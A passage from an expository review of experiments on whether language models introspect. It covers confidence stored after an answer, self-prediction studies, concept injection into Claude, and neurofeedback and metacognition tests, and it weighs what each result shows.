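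Kumaran and colleagues then altered this activity at the line break. Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. Making the same change one token later had no effect. They also replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a different question. When the new activity came from a low-confidence question, a high rating fell, even though the question and answer in the text hadn't changed. Activity from another high-confidence question had no comparable effect.

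A further experiment blocked information from reaching the colon after which the model states its rating. With a short version of the request, blocking information from the line break after the answer changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to store an assessment right after its answer and retrieve it when asked.

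The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence was no better than average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each chosen at random, stated confidence favoured the right answer about 71% of the time, and average token probability did so about 75% of the time.

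This is better evidence than a successful probe, because Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read confidence from several places where changing the activity made no difference to the rating. The activity at the line break, however, did affect what the model output next. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers, mostly did too. Since the activity at the line break is a fixed function of the text before it (apart from rounding), the estimate does not depend on sampling.

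It is less clear that the model is assessing itself. Changing the activity that determines the answer's first token, just before the answer, had no effect on the stated confidence. The model may therefore judge its finished answer as it would judge anyone else's, by how well it fits the question. If so, another model given the same question and answer might do equally well. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

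### Tests of private access

The comparison between a pupil and an onlooker also applies to language models, with a second model as the onlooker. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count a report as introspection, in a "lightweight" sense, if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers from it whether the model's sampling temperature is high or low.

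Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would include someone who learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer. For introspection, they require a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They repeated the elephant test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

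Temperature is unusually hard for a network to detect because the program applies it after the network has calculated its scores. It affects only which tokens are drawn. A network could in principle detect that its sentence contained tokens it had given low scores, but these models evidently didn't. Their failure is little evidence about whether a model has access to its own confidence, because that confidence would have to come from the network itself.

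In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a positive result with a different task. They asked models to predict a property of an answer without giving the answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Without further training, models did badly. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

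One of their results concerns a model's uncertainty about its own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, with no information about such probabilities. Even so, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points on a task with animal names. A model trained on another model's behaviour had an error of 21.3 points. Llama seems to have used a distribution over its own possible answers without first producing any of them.

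Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates its answer in its earlier layers and works out the requested property of that answer in later ones. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write, since they can't simulate a whole review in a single pass. The models were also no better than other models at predicting whether a follow-up like "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%).

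Another explanation for the positive results is that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model is bound to resemble itself more than a different model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. For pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they recorded which sentence each model gave a higher probability and which it chose when asked for the better English sentence.

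If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They did not, either in the grammar experiment or in a second experiment on predicting words. Even the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities was weak, with correlations on the grammar task never above 0.25. These results show that a fair test of introspection needs a comparison model as similar as possible to the one being tested. They don't refute Binder's experiment, because these models had no training in self-prediction and the quantities were different.

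Researchers can avoid the onlooker problem by changing the network's activity without leaving a trace in the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity that goes with a concept, added it to a Claude model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected.

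The main worry is that the injection may only make the model more likely to mention the concept, while the question prompts it to describe that as a thought. The low rate of false alarms is evidence against a general tendency to say yes, but the injection could still disturb the network in some broader way that triggers the claim. Noticing a pattern an experimenter planted is also different from knowing how likely an answer is to be right.

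A model with real access to its own states might also be able to control them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Each had to repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without being told that a probe was calculating the score from its internal activity. An earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues had reported success in a similar task, but those models could choose their words, so a model could raise a "morality" score just by writing something kind.

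When the sentence was fixed, the models largely lost this control. In one set of tests, the probe's reading for how positive a sentence was rose over the session whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or was random. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied from model to model. The result leaves open whether the models could monitor states they couldn't control, as people can feel their heart racing without being able to slow it.

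The most useful design comes from research on animals. Christopher Ackerman adapted it in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). In one of his games, a model decides whether to answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate whose accuracy it has seen, much as Hampton's monkeys could decline a test. The game doesn't rely on the model's reports of its confidence. Ackerman found that leading models released since early 2024 made some use of their own confidence, although the effect was limited and varied between models of similar ability.

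As with the dolphin's tones, the main rival explanation is that some questions are recognisably hard. The questions that best distinguish this from self-knowledge are those that most models get right and this one gets wrong, or the other way round.

All these experiments, including the ones published in 2026, used models from 2025 or earlier, so their negative results may not hold for newer systems. Some evidence suggests that models' access to their own states improves with ability. Binder's team found almost no self-prediction advantage in GPT-3.5 but a clear one in GPT-4o, and the most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's experiments. But a more capable model is also better at predicting other models, so a test on newer systems would have to compare a model's self-predictions with those of an equally capable model.
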